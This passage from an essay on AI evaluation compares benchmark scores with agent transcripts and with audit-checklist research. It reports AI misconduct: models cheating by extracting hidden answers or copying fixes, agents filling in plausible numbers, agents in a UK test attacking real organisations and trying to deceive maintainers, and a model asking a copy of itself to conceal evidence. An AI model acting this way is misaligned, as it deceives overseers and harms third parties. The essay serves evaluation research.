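The first published scores came three months later, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company tested models on fixed conversations that might elicit flattery. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better, and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040. In an early trial with real users, the faster GPT-5 model gave sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users.

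OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model can learn to score well with a grader without improving in ways the grader doesn't measure, so the trial with real users is better evidence than the test, though less so if the same grader scored both. The comparison used the latest GPT-4o, not the withdrawn version, so it doesn't show whether the new test would have caught the April update.

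Sycophancy tests have become common at two leading developers, but it is too early to call them standard. Anthropic included sycophancy in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.5, and later found half as much of it in Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship advice. In October 2025, OpenAI created new test sets as part of its work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) added mental health and emotional reliance to the standard release tests, and reported slightly worse results on emotional reliance for both new models. It gave no sycophancy score, and neither did OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results. A test of emotional reliance can't replace a sycophancy test, because a model can praise a bad business idea, such as a soggy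 cereal cafe, to someone who has no emotional attachment to the model.

A longer list also doesn't settle what to do when the evidence conflicts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), one of ChatGPT's new models did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers during its trial with users, and released the model while promising to investigate the disparity. This trial gave better evidence than the one in April 2025, because OpenAI was now looking for harmful answers and not only for signs that users were happy. Still, small trials are poor at detecting rare harms, as OpenAI had acknowledged for GPT-5.1. Suppose one in 10,000 of the old model's answers is harmful and a trial covers 20,000 answers. The old model would give two harmful answers on average. A model twice as bad would give four on average, but about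 one trial in four would still find two or fewer.

Other incidents have also lengthened the list. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation the previous month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the stricter controls that followed, including new alignment tests that could block even internal use of the model.

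Adding a test after each failure protects against a repeat, but the next problem may be a different one. By early 2026 users were complaining that GPT-5.2 was overbearing. Data Phoenix, an AI newsletter, says the model told people to take a breath and that they were "not broken", and that some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks were unlikely to reveal such problems. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 1.000, the maximum, in OpenAI's simulated mental health conversations. That score is the share of replies that don't break safety policy, so treating an ordinary question as a crisis doesn't lower it.

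## What agent benchmark scores omit and transcripts show

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses each step itself until it finishes a task or gives up. The transcript of a single attempt can be as long as a novel, but most agent benchmarks reduce it to a pass or a fail. Their scores therefore leave out far more than OpenAI's scores for chatbot replies did.

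### From a transcript to a pass or a fail

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming skill, has 500 problems, each from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The agent gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and submits a changed version of the code. A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other already passed and should still pass, which shows that the change broke nothing else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

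This procedure checks only the final code, not how the agent produced it. An agent that works out what is wrong passes, but so does one that makes random changes until something works, or one that finds the official fix online and copies it. An agent also passes if it repairs the bug and then falsely tells its user that it ran safety checks.

Failures also have different causes. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early study of 6,390 transcripts, in which agents based on nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks. One agent refused the task in 10 per cent of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30 per cent. Several tended to give up on difficult tasks. A pass rate counts all of these the same as a serious attempt that fell short. A reviewer assessing how dangerous a model could be has to tell them apart, because someone may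 find a way round a refusal.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks. They spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, in which agents wrote code, navigated websites, worked on scientific problems and served simulated airline customers. A shared program set up the tasks and recorded what the agents did.

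The researchers then examined 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks, about one for every ten runs. They used Docent, a tool that uses a language model (here GPT-5) to search transcripts for behaviour a researcher has described. Their descriptions covered six categories: violations of instructions, failed tool use, recovery from mistakes, checking of results, obstacles in the test environment, and shortcuts or gaming. They started with simple questions for each benchmark and refined them as they saw what the model flagged.

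Some agents had taken shortcuts. On AssistantBench, which gives agents research tasks on the web, agents came across the official answer eight times, either in the benchmark's own dataset or in a scientific paper. They did not always use it, and in one run GPT-4.1 found the answer but chose to keep solving the task itself. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, some agents that couldn't get the code to run filled in plausible numbers.

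Other agents made mistakes that would have cost someone money. In the airline benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 where the rules allowed $100. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks for web agents have the same weakness, since they give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

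The transcripts also showed faults in the tests. On three of the benchmarks, agents had met some obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser, in roughly 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The worst fault was that the instructions for an agent supplied with the official airline benchmark included some of the actual test questions as worked examples. The researchers had already spent $1,000 on runs with this agent when they found out, and they discarded its accuracy results. The wrong charges and refunds came from the same agent. Those mistakes still happened, even though the leaked questions gave it extra help.

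The leaked questions are consistent with narrowing but don't establish it. The file was in the benchmark's public repository, where anyone who used the agent could have read it, and a team satisfied with a score had little reason to look. But earlier users may have noticed the leak without publishing it, or may have had no time to read transcripts whatever method they used. Kapoor and colleagues had no comparison team that worked without scores.

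### Three time horizons from the same runs

Even the score can depend on what evaluators find in the transcripts. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR drops the cheating runs, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours.

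The model's behavior was the same in all three calculations. The figure changes because the horizon depends on where the success rate falls to half, and cheating on long tasks can shift that point a long way. The invented results below, with ten runs at each task length, show how.

| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
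| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 70 per cent at four hours and 40 per cent at 16, so the horizon, the task length at which the rate is one half, is roughly 10 hours. If the evaluators drop the cheating runs, the rate is 67 per cent at 16 hours (four out of six) and 25 per cent at 64 (one out of four), and the horizon is roughly 28 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model still succeeds in 70 per cent of the 64-hour tasks. The rate never falls to half, so the evaluators would have to guess the horizon by extending the curve beyond their longest task.

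Each rule for scoring a cheating run has a drawback. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't use. Dropping it loses data, and in METR's case this removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, but the choice between them greatly affects how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would be an enormous jump. To judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, METR had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI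 had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

A scoring rule can only account for cheating that someone has spotted. If the model cheats unnoticed, all three calculations count the run as a success.

### Unsanctioned actions in a UK government test

In July 2026, UK AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no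 evidence of real-world harm.

A result for the challenge would record whether the agent solved it, but not whether it attacked anyone outside the test. The planned evaluation did not reveal the problem either. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute then reviewed every run with automated scanning and expert reading. Its monitoring was general and came after the fact. The institute is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

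These numbers can't be used to estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the conditions were unusually permissive and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But UK AISI adds that agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions, and that it had not expected anything this serious.

### Two faulty programming tests

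By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the test, so it had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems.

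The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, the hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the problem description. An agent that repairs the bug correctly but gives the function another name fails. Other tests checked for repairs that the description didn't mention.

The 59.4 per cent figure covers only the problems OpenAI chose to review, which were ones a model had struggled with. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. Still, three experts had independently checked each problem in 2024, when OpenAI put the set together to remove faults of this kind. Their checklist already included overly specific tests, so an omission from it can't explain why they let such tests through.

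OpenAI also found that some models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of a problem or its official fix from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Faulty tests had therefore been lowering scores while memorised answers raised them, and readers could not detect either effect from the final percentage.

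OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. By then, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. One reason may be that some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

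The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because it had caught models copying solutions from the projects' version histories. None of the four main categories of fault in OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark covers this copying.

### What the fixed suites contributed

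A defender of benchmark suites could reply that nearly all of these findings came from fixed tests. Kapoor and colleagues gave different models the same tasks, so when one agent guessed and another searched properly, the task did not explain the difference. UK AISI ran Mythos 5 on its challenge 43 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 35 times, which makes its count of 17 actions against two meaningful, although most of the 17 came from one long effort by a single agent. If every tester had improvised, nobody could have separated the model's behaviour from the tester's choices.

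Shared tests also let outsiders check past results. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an example. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find information about later fixes in a project's version history. Because the benchmark's organisers publish transcripts of leaderboard entries, other people could work out how much this had affected past results. CAISI itself learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran the benchmark without internet access, while CAISI ran it with access, a difference that the scores alone would not have revealed.

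This is a good argument against abolishing fixed suites, but a much weaker defence of a review that runs the suite, copies the score into a report and deletes the transcripts. A suite also yields transcripts only for the tasks it contains, so reading them carefully can't make up for subjects the suite leaves out.

### Too many transcripts to read

One person working full time would need more than six years to read the 6,390 transcripts from UK AISI's early study, at two hours per transcript. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who are staff of UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, call reading everything impractical for large datasets. They recommend reading a sample and choosing some of it deliberately. For instance, evaluators might pick runs that succeeded suspiciously quickly, or runs by agents that solved hard tasks and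 failed easy ones.

A small sample of transcripts can easily miss rare behaviour. Someone who read five of UK AISI's 122 runs at random would have missed all ten bad ones about two times in three. Cheating on benchmarks can be rarer still. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old transcripts and found that agents had solved a task by looking up the answer online in at least 0.3 per cent of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

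Language models can process far more transcripts than people can read. The system in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) gives each transcript to several models, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark and information about the intended solution. Each model outputs a description of any cheating it detects, the relevant messages and a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI averages these scores and reports cases with an average of at least 5. People then check the models' findings, which takes much less time than reading every transcript.

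### How reliable are automated readers?

Kapoor and colleagues had people check at least 30 of Docent's flags on each of three benchmarks, and 87, 94 and 100 per cent of the checked flags were correct. This share, called precision, doesn't show how many cases the tool missed. Suppose agents cheated in 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and a tool flags 20 transcripts, 18 of them correctly. Its precision is 90 per cent, but it has missed 32 of the 50 cases. To find those, someone would have to read transcripts the tool didn't flag. Kapoor and colleagues did not try to measure misses because the transcripts were so long and complex.

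Keyword searches miss transcripts that use different wording. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and then found clear refusals that used none of them. Language models handle varied wording better, but some start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and some report content that isn't there. Models also tend to lose track of long transcripts, which people have the least time to read. The guide therefore tells evaluators to check a sample of the transcripts that the tool did not flag.

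OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro allows a rough comparison between human and AI reviewers, although both read test material as well as transcripts. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Engineers reviewed the same tasks, five to a task, and found 249 broken. The engineers were more likely to see several faults in one task, and they chose tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents. Nobody knows for certain who was right in the disputed cases, but OpenAI regards the agents' labels as conservative.

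The engineers also worked only on tasks that the filter had flagged. If the filter had missed some kind of fault completely, the engineers would not have found it in the other 445 tasks, even with five careful engineers on each flagged task.

### Search instructions as a new checklist

An automated reader needs instructions on what to look for, and these can easily become another checklist. Kapoor and colleagues had six headings, and CAISI's reviewers get a list of known cheating methods. If the tool flags only what is listed, and people read only what it flags, everyone can miss the same unlisted behaviour, just as two reviewers with the same checklist can.

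The people who build these tools have tried to guard against this. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to read some transcripts before deciding what to search for. Both they and CAISI include an "other" category so that the model can report odd behaviour that fits nowhere else. Dubois and colleagues say that this sometimes turns up new examples, which is encouraging but is not a measurement. An evaluator could test whether a detailed rubric makes models miss unusual behaviour by planting some in transcripts and comparing models given the rubric with models told only to report anything strange.

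CAISI also used deliberately broad searches while developing its rubric. In one, it asked models to flag any successful solution that differed from the expected one. This can catch a trick that nobody has thought of, because reviewers need to specify only what should have happened, not what might go wrong. But the search requires a known solution and covers only successes, so it would not flag an agent that attacked a stranger's project and still failed its task.

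Evaluators can correct a bad rubric later if they have kept the transcripts. They can add a category and run the search again, as CAISI and UK AISI have done with their old evaluations. A reviewer who forgot to ask an engineer something in an interview would have to go back to the engineer.

A second search helps only if the transcript shows what the agent was doing. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested OpenAI would also catch something worse. But it said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. METR does not think an outside evaluator can rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal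 systems.

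## Financial auditors with and without fraud checklists

None of the AI cases so far had a second team that examined the same system without the checklist or the scores. Accounting researchers have made this comparison since at least the late 1980s. They give auditors the same file on a company, give some a checklist, and compare the two groups' judgements. These auditors review accounts for a living, so they are a better stand-in for AI evaluators than the students in many experiments on judgement.

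A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances, which includes considering whether managers have falsified them. Managers who falsify accounts try to hide it, so auditors look for "red flags", circumstances that often accompany fraud, such as bonuses that depend on very ambitious sales targets. The American auditing standard SAS No. 82, reproduced in PCAOB's *AU Section 316A*, required auditors to assess the risk of fraud specifically and gave them categories of risk factors to consider. It applied to accounts for periods ending on or after December 15, 1997.

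### Lower fraud ratings with a checklist

In an experiment published in 1989, Pincus gave some auditors a questionnaire about red flags and others none. Wood summarises the results in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*. When the company in the file was honest, the questionnaire made no significant difference to how likely auditors thought fraud was. When the company was fraudulent, auditors with the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those without it.

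The questionnaire therefore seems to have brought auditors' ratings of the fraudulent company closer to their ratings of the honest one. If it had lowered every rating by a point, an audit firm could have corrected for that by investigating at a lower score, but changing the threshold can't correct for a smaller gap between the two companies. Pincus offered two possible reasons. The auditors with the questionnaire may have considered fewer of the relevant facts, or they may have weighed good and bad signs evenly while the others concentrated on the bad ones.

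Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found a similar effect with 69 auditors. Their case was based on a real fraud that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action against. Auditors who used a standard checklist with the SAS No. 82 categories rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one.

This experiment included only a fraudulent company, so an auditor who suspected every client would have done best. It therefore can't show whether the checklist made auditors worse at telling fraud from honesty or just more trusting. All 69 professionals also judged the same company, and the same checklist might have raised the ratings of a company whose fraud better matched the checklist's categories.

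A checklist that leads auditors to rate fraud risk too low may make them less likely to consult a fraud specialist. Asare and Wright found that auditors who rated the risk higher were more inclined to consult one, though they did not plan better tests for fraud.

Neither result shows narrowing in the strict sense, because the auditors gave one overall rating and nobody recorded which problems they had found. An auditor could notice every red flag in the file, including those not on the checklist, and still rate the risk too low by giving the most serious ones too little weight.

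### Irrelevant facts and an incomplete replication

Wood suspected that checklists make auditors more susceptible to dilution, the tendency of irrelevant facts to weaken the effect of relevant ones. She reasoned that auditors treat a list of red flags as a description of a typical fraudulent company and compare the client with it. Any detail that doesn't match would then reassure them a little, even if it has nothing to do with fraud.

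She tested this on 140 senior auditors from the Big Four accounting firms, who had a little over three years' experience on average. Each read a file about a fictional college textbook publisher. In the riskier version, the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats and managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals. In the safer version, the board had six outside directors and managers received a salary. Half of the files also contained irrelevant facts, such as that the company had cancelled one of its 11 holidays. About half of the auditors ticked "yes" or "no" for each of 19 red flags as they read. All the auditors then rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 9.

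| Version of the file | Checklist | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Fall in the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | Yes | 5.58 | 4.82 | 0.76 |
| Safer | No | 5.61 | 5.37 | 0.24 |
| Riskier | Yes | 7.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Riskier | No | 6.07 | 6.60 | −0.53 |

On average, irrelevant facts lowered the ratings of auditors with the checklist by 0.63 and hardly changed those of auditors without it. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The difference is also clearest in the riskier version, where much of it arises because auditors without a checklist became more suspicious when they read the irrelevant facts. That increase may well be chance, since a cancelled holiday gives little reason to suspect fraud.

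The ratings in the table also don't replicate Pincus's main result. When the file on the riskier company contained only relevant facts, auditors with the checklist rated it higher than auditors without it did, 7.00 against 6.07. Averaged over both kinds of file, auditors with the checklist rated the riskier company about 1.5 points above the safer one, compared with about 0.8 points for auditors without it. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance too, but it doesn't suggest that the checklist made auditors worse at telling the two companies apart.

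One reason may be that the checklist suited the case. Its items included control by a small group and unrealistic sales incentives, which were the features that separated the two versions. A checklist that includes a client's problem should help an auditor see it. Wood did not test the harder situation, in which the client's problem is missing from the checklist.

### The standard audit programme

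Asare and Wright came closer to testing for narrowing in the second part of their experiment, when the auditors planned their work. Some auditors started from a standard audit programme, which lists the procedures the team will carry out, such as writing to customers to confirm what they owe. Others had to design their own. The researchers compared each plan with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

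Auditors who had the standard programme designed a less effective programme for detecting the fraud than those without it. They were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist, so they didn't make up for the weaker plan by seeking help. An audit plan sets out what a reviewer intends to examine, so its quality is much more relevant to the question about AI checklists than a risk rating is.

A standard audit procedure can miss fraud. Suppose a company has made up ten customers. Under the standard programme, the auditor writes to customers at the addresses in the company's records and asks them to confirm their debts. The managers control those addresses, so they send back ten convincing replies. An auditor planning from scratch might first check a public register to see whether the customers exist. The standard letter works well against honest bookkeeping errors, but an auditor who already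 has it in the plan may think the register check is unnecessary.

AI evaluators who start from an existing benchmark suite could be similarly tempted to add a few tests and call the plan complete. Asare and Wright's experiment is some evidence that professionals do this, but it tested one fraud and one standard programme, and it compared written plans, not finished audits.

### Spillover from a clean disclosure checklist

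A checklist can also influence a judgement it has no bearing on. Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker tested this in a 2013 working paper, *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, with 55 auditors from two Dutch offices of one Big Four firm. The auditors judged two accounting methods used by a fictional company. Both were aggressive, meaning that managers had stretched the rules in their own favour, but neither explicitly broke an international accounting standard.

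The first concerned a patent that had lost value. The company's books carried it at €12 million before the write-down. The company could have sold the patent for €11 million after costs, which would have meant a loss of €1 million, but managers chose a different valuation of €9 million and recorded a loss of €3 million. They had already missed their bonus for the year, and a bigger loss now leaves less to write off later, which makes future profits look better.

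The second method made current profits look better. The company was building a terminal over six years and recorded income based on the share of the expected total cost it had already spent. Costs in the first two years were higher than the company had calculated, but managers kept their original estimate of €100 million for the whole project. A low estimate makes the project look more profitable and closer to completion.

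About half of the auditors first completed a disclosure checklist, with 14 items for the patent and 11 for the terminal, all taken from a checklist in actual use. For each item, the auditor ticked whether the accounts contained a piece of information, such as the size of the loss or the valuation method. The accounts contained everything relevant, but these disclosures had no bearing on whether the valuation was reasonable. Similarly, a report on an AI test can state its sample size, grading method and date even if the test is bad.

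Everyone then rated the acceptability of each method on an eleven-point scale. The average rating for the patent was 6.22 with the checklist and 4.21 without it. For the terminal, it was 5.78 with the checklist and 4.21 without it. Both differences are close to one standard deviation, which is large for a checklist that contained no information about the question. Effects found in small experiments often shrink in larger repeat experiments, and this one had fewer than 30 auditors in each group.

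The checklist made auditors more lenient, but we can't say that it made them wrong, because the researchers designed the cases to be ambiguous and told the auditors that there was no single correct answer. Auditors with the checklist also went through the accounts again item by item, while those without it rated the methods straight after reading about them. Some of the leniency could therefore have come from greater familiarity with the accounts. A third group that spent the same time writing a summary would have helped to separate the effect of familiarity from that of the checklist.

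A clean result may not be what reassured the auditors, since not all of them got one. On average they marked about two of the 14 patent items and nearly three of the 11 terminal items as not disclosed, although a few of those items didn't apply to the case. If the auditors had been relying on the result, those who marked more items as missing should have been stricter about the accounting methods, but they weren't. It looks more as if completing the form made them less critical, though in a group this small, a moderate relationship between missing items and strictness could easily go undetected.

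### When management hires the auditor

Van Rinsum and colleagues also varied who had hired the auditor. Dutch companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which oversees it. Half of the auditors read that management had hired them and would hear their findings. The others read that they worked for an independent audit committee drawn from the supervisory board.

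Averaged across the checklist and no-checklist conditions, ratings did not differ significantly between auditors who worked for management and those who worked for the committee. But the checklist had a much larger effect on the auditors who worked for management. They gave the lowest ratings of the four groups without it and the highest with it.

This pattern is odd if auditors simply favour whoever pays them. Perhaps auditors are wary when they know that management hired them. Without the checklist, these auditors also thought the accounting less ethical than the committee's auditors did. The researchers suggest that a completed checklist gives auditors a respectable reason to reach the conclusion the client would like. The auditors don't seem to have done this knowingly, since on average they were neutral or disagreed when asked whether they had thought about who appointed them.

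Asking reviewers whether they feel independent is therefore unlikely to reveal the problem. The result would matter for AI, where companies often hire their own reviewers, as employers do under New York City's law, or decide how much access to give them. But it comes from four groups of about 14 people each. An earlier experiment by Koch and colleagues, which van Rinsum and colleagues describe, also found no overall effect of the client. Auditors whom management had hired were more lenient only under strong pressure to keep the client.

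The published version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors’ Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2018), puts more emphasis on the bias towards management and attributes it to "a less critical state of mind". It reports two cases judged by experienced auditors at one Big Four firm, so it appears to be the same experiment, not independent support. In an article for Rotterdam School of Management (2017), van Rinsum recommends that auditors begin by expecting mistakes and considering why managers might want to mislead them. He also recommends giving audit committees more influence and management less. Firms could do both and keep their checklists, and the working paper says they shouldn't simply ban them.

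### Checklists that helped or made no difference

Other experiments found benefits. Van Rinsum and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which Bierstaker and Thibodeau had auditors look for weaknesses in a company's internal controls, the safeguards it uses to prevent errors and theft. Auditors with a questionnaire identified more weaknesses than those without one. A missing safeguard, such as a second signature on large payments, leaves nothing in the file for an auditor to notice, but a questionnaire prompts the auditor to check for it. In a 1996 experiment by Bonner, Libby and Nelson, a checklist that helped auditors recall what they knew improved their estimates of probability.

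In a 1997 study by Eining, Jones and Loebbecke, auditors with a checklist did no better or worse than auditors without one at assessing the likelihood of management fraud. A third group, which used an expert system (a program that does more of the reasoning for the user), was better at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones. This suggests that auditors needed more help drawing a conclusion from the warning signs than noticing them.

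The type of task probably explains some of the disagreement. Companies need many of the same safeguards, so a checklist made for one client is likely to suit the next. Fraud varies more, and people who commit it try to avoid what auditors usually check. AI reviews include both kinds of work. A checklist suits checking whether a developer keeps records of its tests, but detecting that a model has learned to exploit a scoring program is more like detecting fraud.

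Open-ended questions and prompts offer a middle course between a checklist and no help at all. The Journal of Accountancy refers to an unnamed study in which auditors who answered open-ended questions, and so had to develop their own fraud risk factors, outperformed those who relied on a checklist. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* reports a similar experiment, in which auditors identified more relevant fraud risks when a prompt made them connect the red flags to what managers were trying to achieve. For instance, an auditor who sees that a company is close to breaching the terms of its loan would ask which figures a worried manager would be most tempted to change.

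### How auditors decide they have seen enough

All these experiments gave auditors a small file and asked for a judgement. In a real audit, auditors also have to decide when to stop reading. In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding studied how 20 experienced auditors in Sydney made that decision and whether a checklist changed it.

Each auditor received 89 documents, 124 pages in all, about a company based on a real Australian wine producer. The task was to identify the significant risks that would affect the planning of an audit. The researchers and their colleagues had agreed on seven such risks beforehand. The auditors could read whatever they liked, in any order, and thought aloud as they worked. The researchers then classified what they said according to three stopping rules:

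- Under a threshold rule, the auditor stops after collecting a set amount of evidence, or when another document adds too little to be worth reading.
- Under a mental list rule, the auditor has certain items in mind, such as loans, stock and dealings with related companies, and stops after covering them all.
- Under a mental model rule, the auditor builds up a picture of how the business works and compares it with experience of other businesses. If sales have fallen but the stock of unsold wine hasn't grown, something is missing from the picture and the auditor keeps reading. The search ends when the contradictions have gone.

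The mental list is a checklist the auditor keeps in memory, and like a printed one, it takes no account of anything peculiar to the client. Auditors mixed approaches but mostly used the mental model, which accounted for an average of 75 per cent of the relevant reasoning. Those who relied more on a mental list tended to read fewer documents (a correlation of −0.50).

The evidence that the mental model works better is mixed. Auditors who used it more tended to find more of the seven risks (correlation 0.45, p = 0.048). But when the researchers split the auditors into two groups, the heavier users found fewer risks on average (2.78) than the lighter users (3.36), though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One auditor used the mental model for 95 per cent of the reasoning and found six risks, while another used it for 93 per cent and found three. With only 20 auditors, one or two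 such results can change the correlation considerably.

Nine of the auditors also received a generic checklist of 20 items, each with a reference to the key document. Using it was optional. Four looked at it and three used it, generally at the end, to make sure they had forgotten nothing. Auditors with access to the list found 3.2 risks on average and the others found 3.0. These figures are compatible with an effect of one whole risk in either direction, so they don't show that checklists are harmless. They are even weaker evidence about the effect of using a checklist, because only three auditors used one.

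Managers found more risks on average when they had the checklist (4.75 against 3.17), and the less experienced seniors found fewer (2.0 against 2.8), but the interaction between rank and checklist was not statistically significant. The averages are also weak evidence that checklists help experts and constrain beginners because only one of the four managers with a checklist used it, and White and Harding found no sign that it led that manager to any additional risks.

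The experiment does show that people given an optional checklist need not stop looking when they reach the end of it, but not whether they would stop there if the checklist were compulsory. White and Harding point out that nobody was going to hold their participants accountable, so they had little reason to choose the safer option of following the checklist. They also cite an experiment by Glover, Prawitt and Spilker in which users relied too heavily on a checklist they knew to be inaccurate. In real audits, inspectors may later review the auditor's work. Van Rinsum and colleagues quote business respondents to a European Commission consultation, who complained that auditors had come to focus on checklists to satisfy those inspectors. These are clients' complaints rather than measurements, but they are consistent with the idea that auditors follow checklists more closely when they expect to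 be held accountable.

### Tailored lists and formal scoring

Critics of checklists may have tested poorly designed ones. Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, argue that some of the criticism applies only to generic lists whose users combine the answers by judgement. After reviewing the research, they recommend tailoring a fraud checklist to the client and the task, and using a formal rule to turn the answers into a risk rating.

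Neither idea was entirely new. An earlier paper, *Measurement and Combination of Red Flags*, had noted that authoritative guidance for auditors listed red flags without explaining how to combine them. It also objected to treating a red flag as either present or absent, since a company can be slightly or desperately short of cash.

A formal rule could help with the kind of misjudgement that Pincus and Wood describe. Suppose an auditor goes through Wood's 19 red flags and finds two, a board that one family controls and pay that depends on aggressive sales goals. The auditor answers "no" to the other 17, so the completed checklist looks reassuring. The audit firm could give those two red flags five points each and the others one point each, and send any client with eight points or more to a fraud specialist. This client scores 10, and the 17 "no" answers can't lower the score. Wood likewise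 suggests calculating the first rating mechanically from the auditor's answers. She also suggests having a senior auditor complete the checklist and a more experienced manager decide the rating.

The 1997 expert system results give this reply some support, and it is a fair objection to judging all checklists by the fraud experiments. But Boritz and Timoshenko propose a framework and interpret other people's studies. They don't report an experiment in which a tailored list beats unaided judgement. Their proposals also do little about spillover. The disclosure checklist had no bearing on whether the accounting was reasonable, so a formal rule for combining its answers would only have given a more precise measure of disclosure.

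A formal rule also needs weights, which have to come from past frauds or expert opinion, and it gives no points to a red flag that isn't on the list. In Thomson Reuters' *SEC’s Top Accountant Emphasizes Auditors’ Role in Detecting Corporate Fraud*, the SEC's chief accountant, Munter, tells auditors that the guidelines in their standards are examples and "not intended to be exhaustive". Tailoring a list to the client can fill some of the gaps, but someone has to study the client first, without a tailored list to follow.

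## Experiments with incomplete fault trees and medical images

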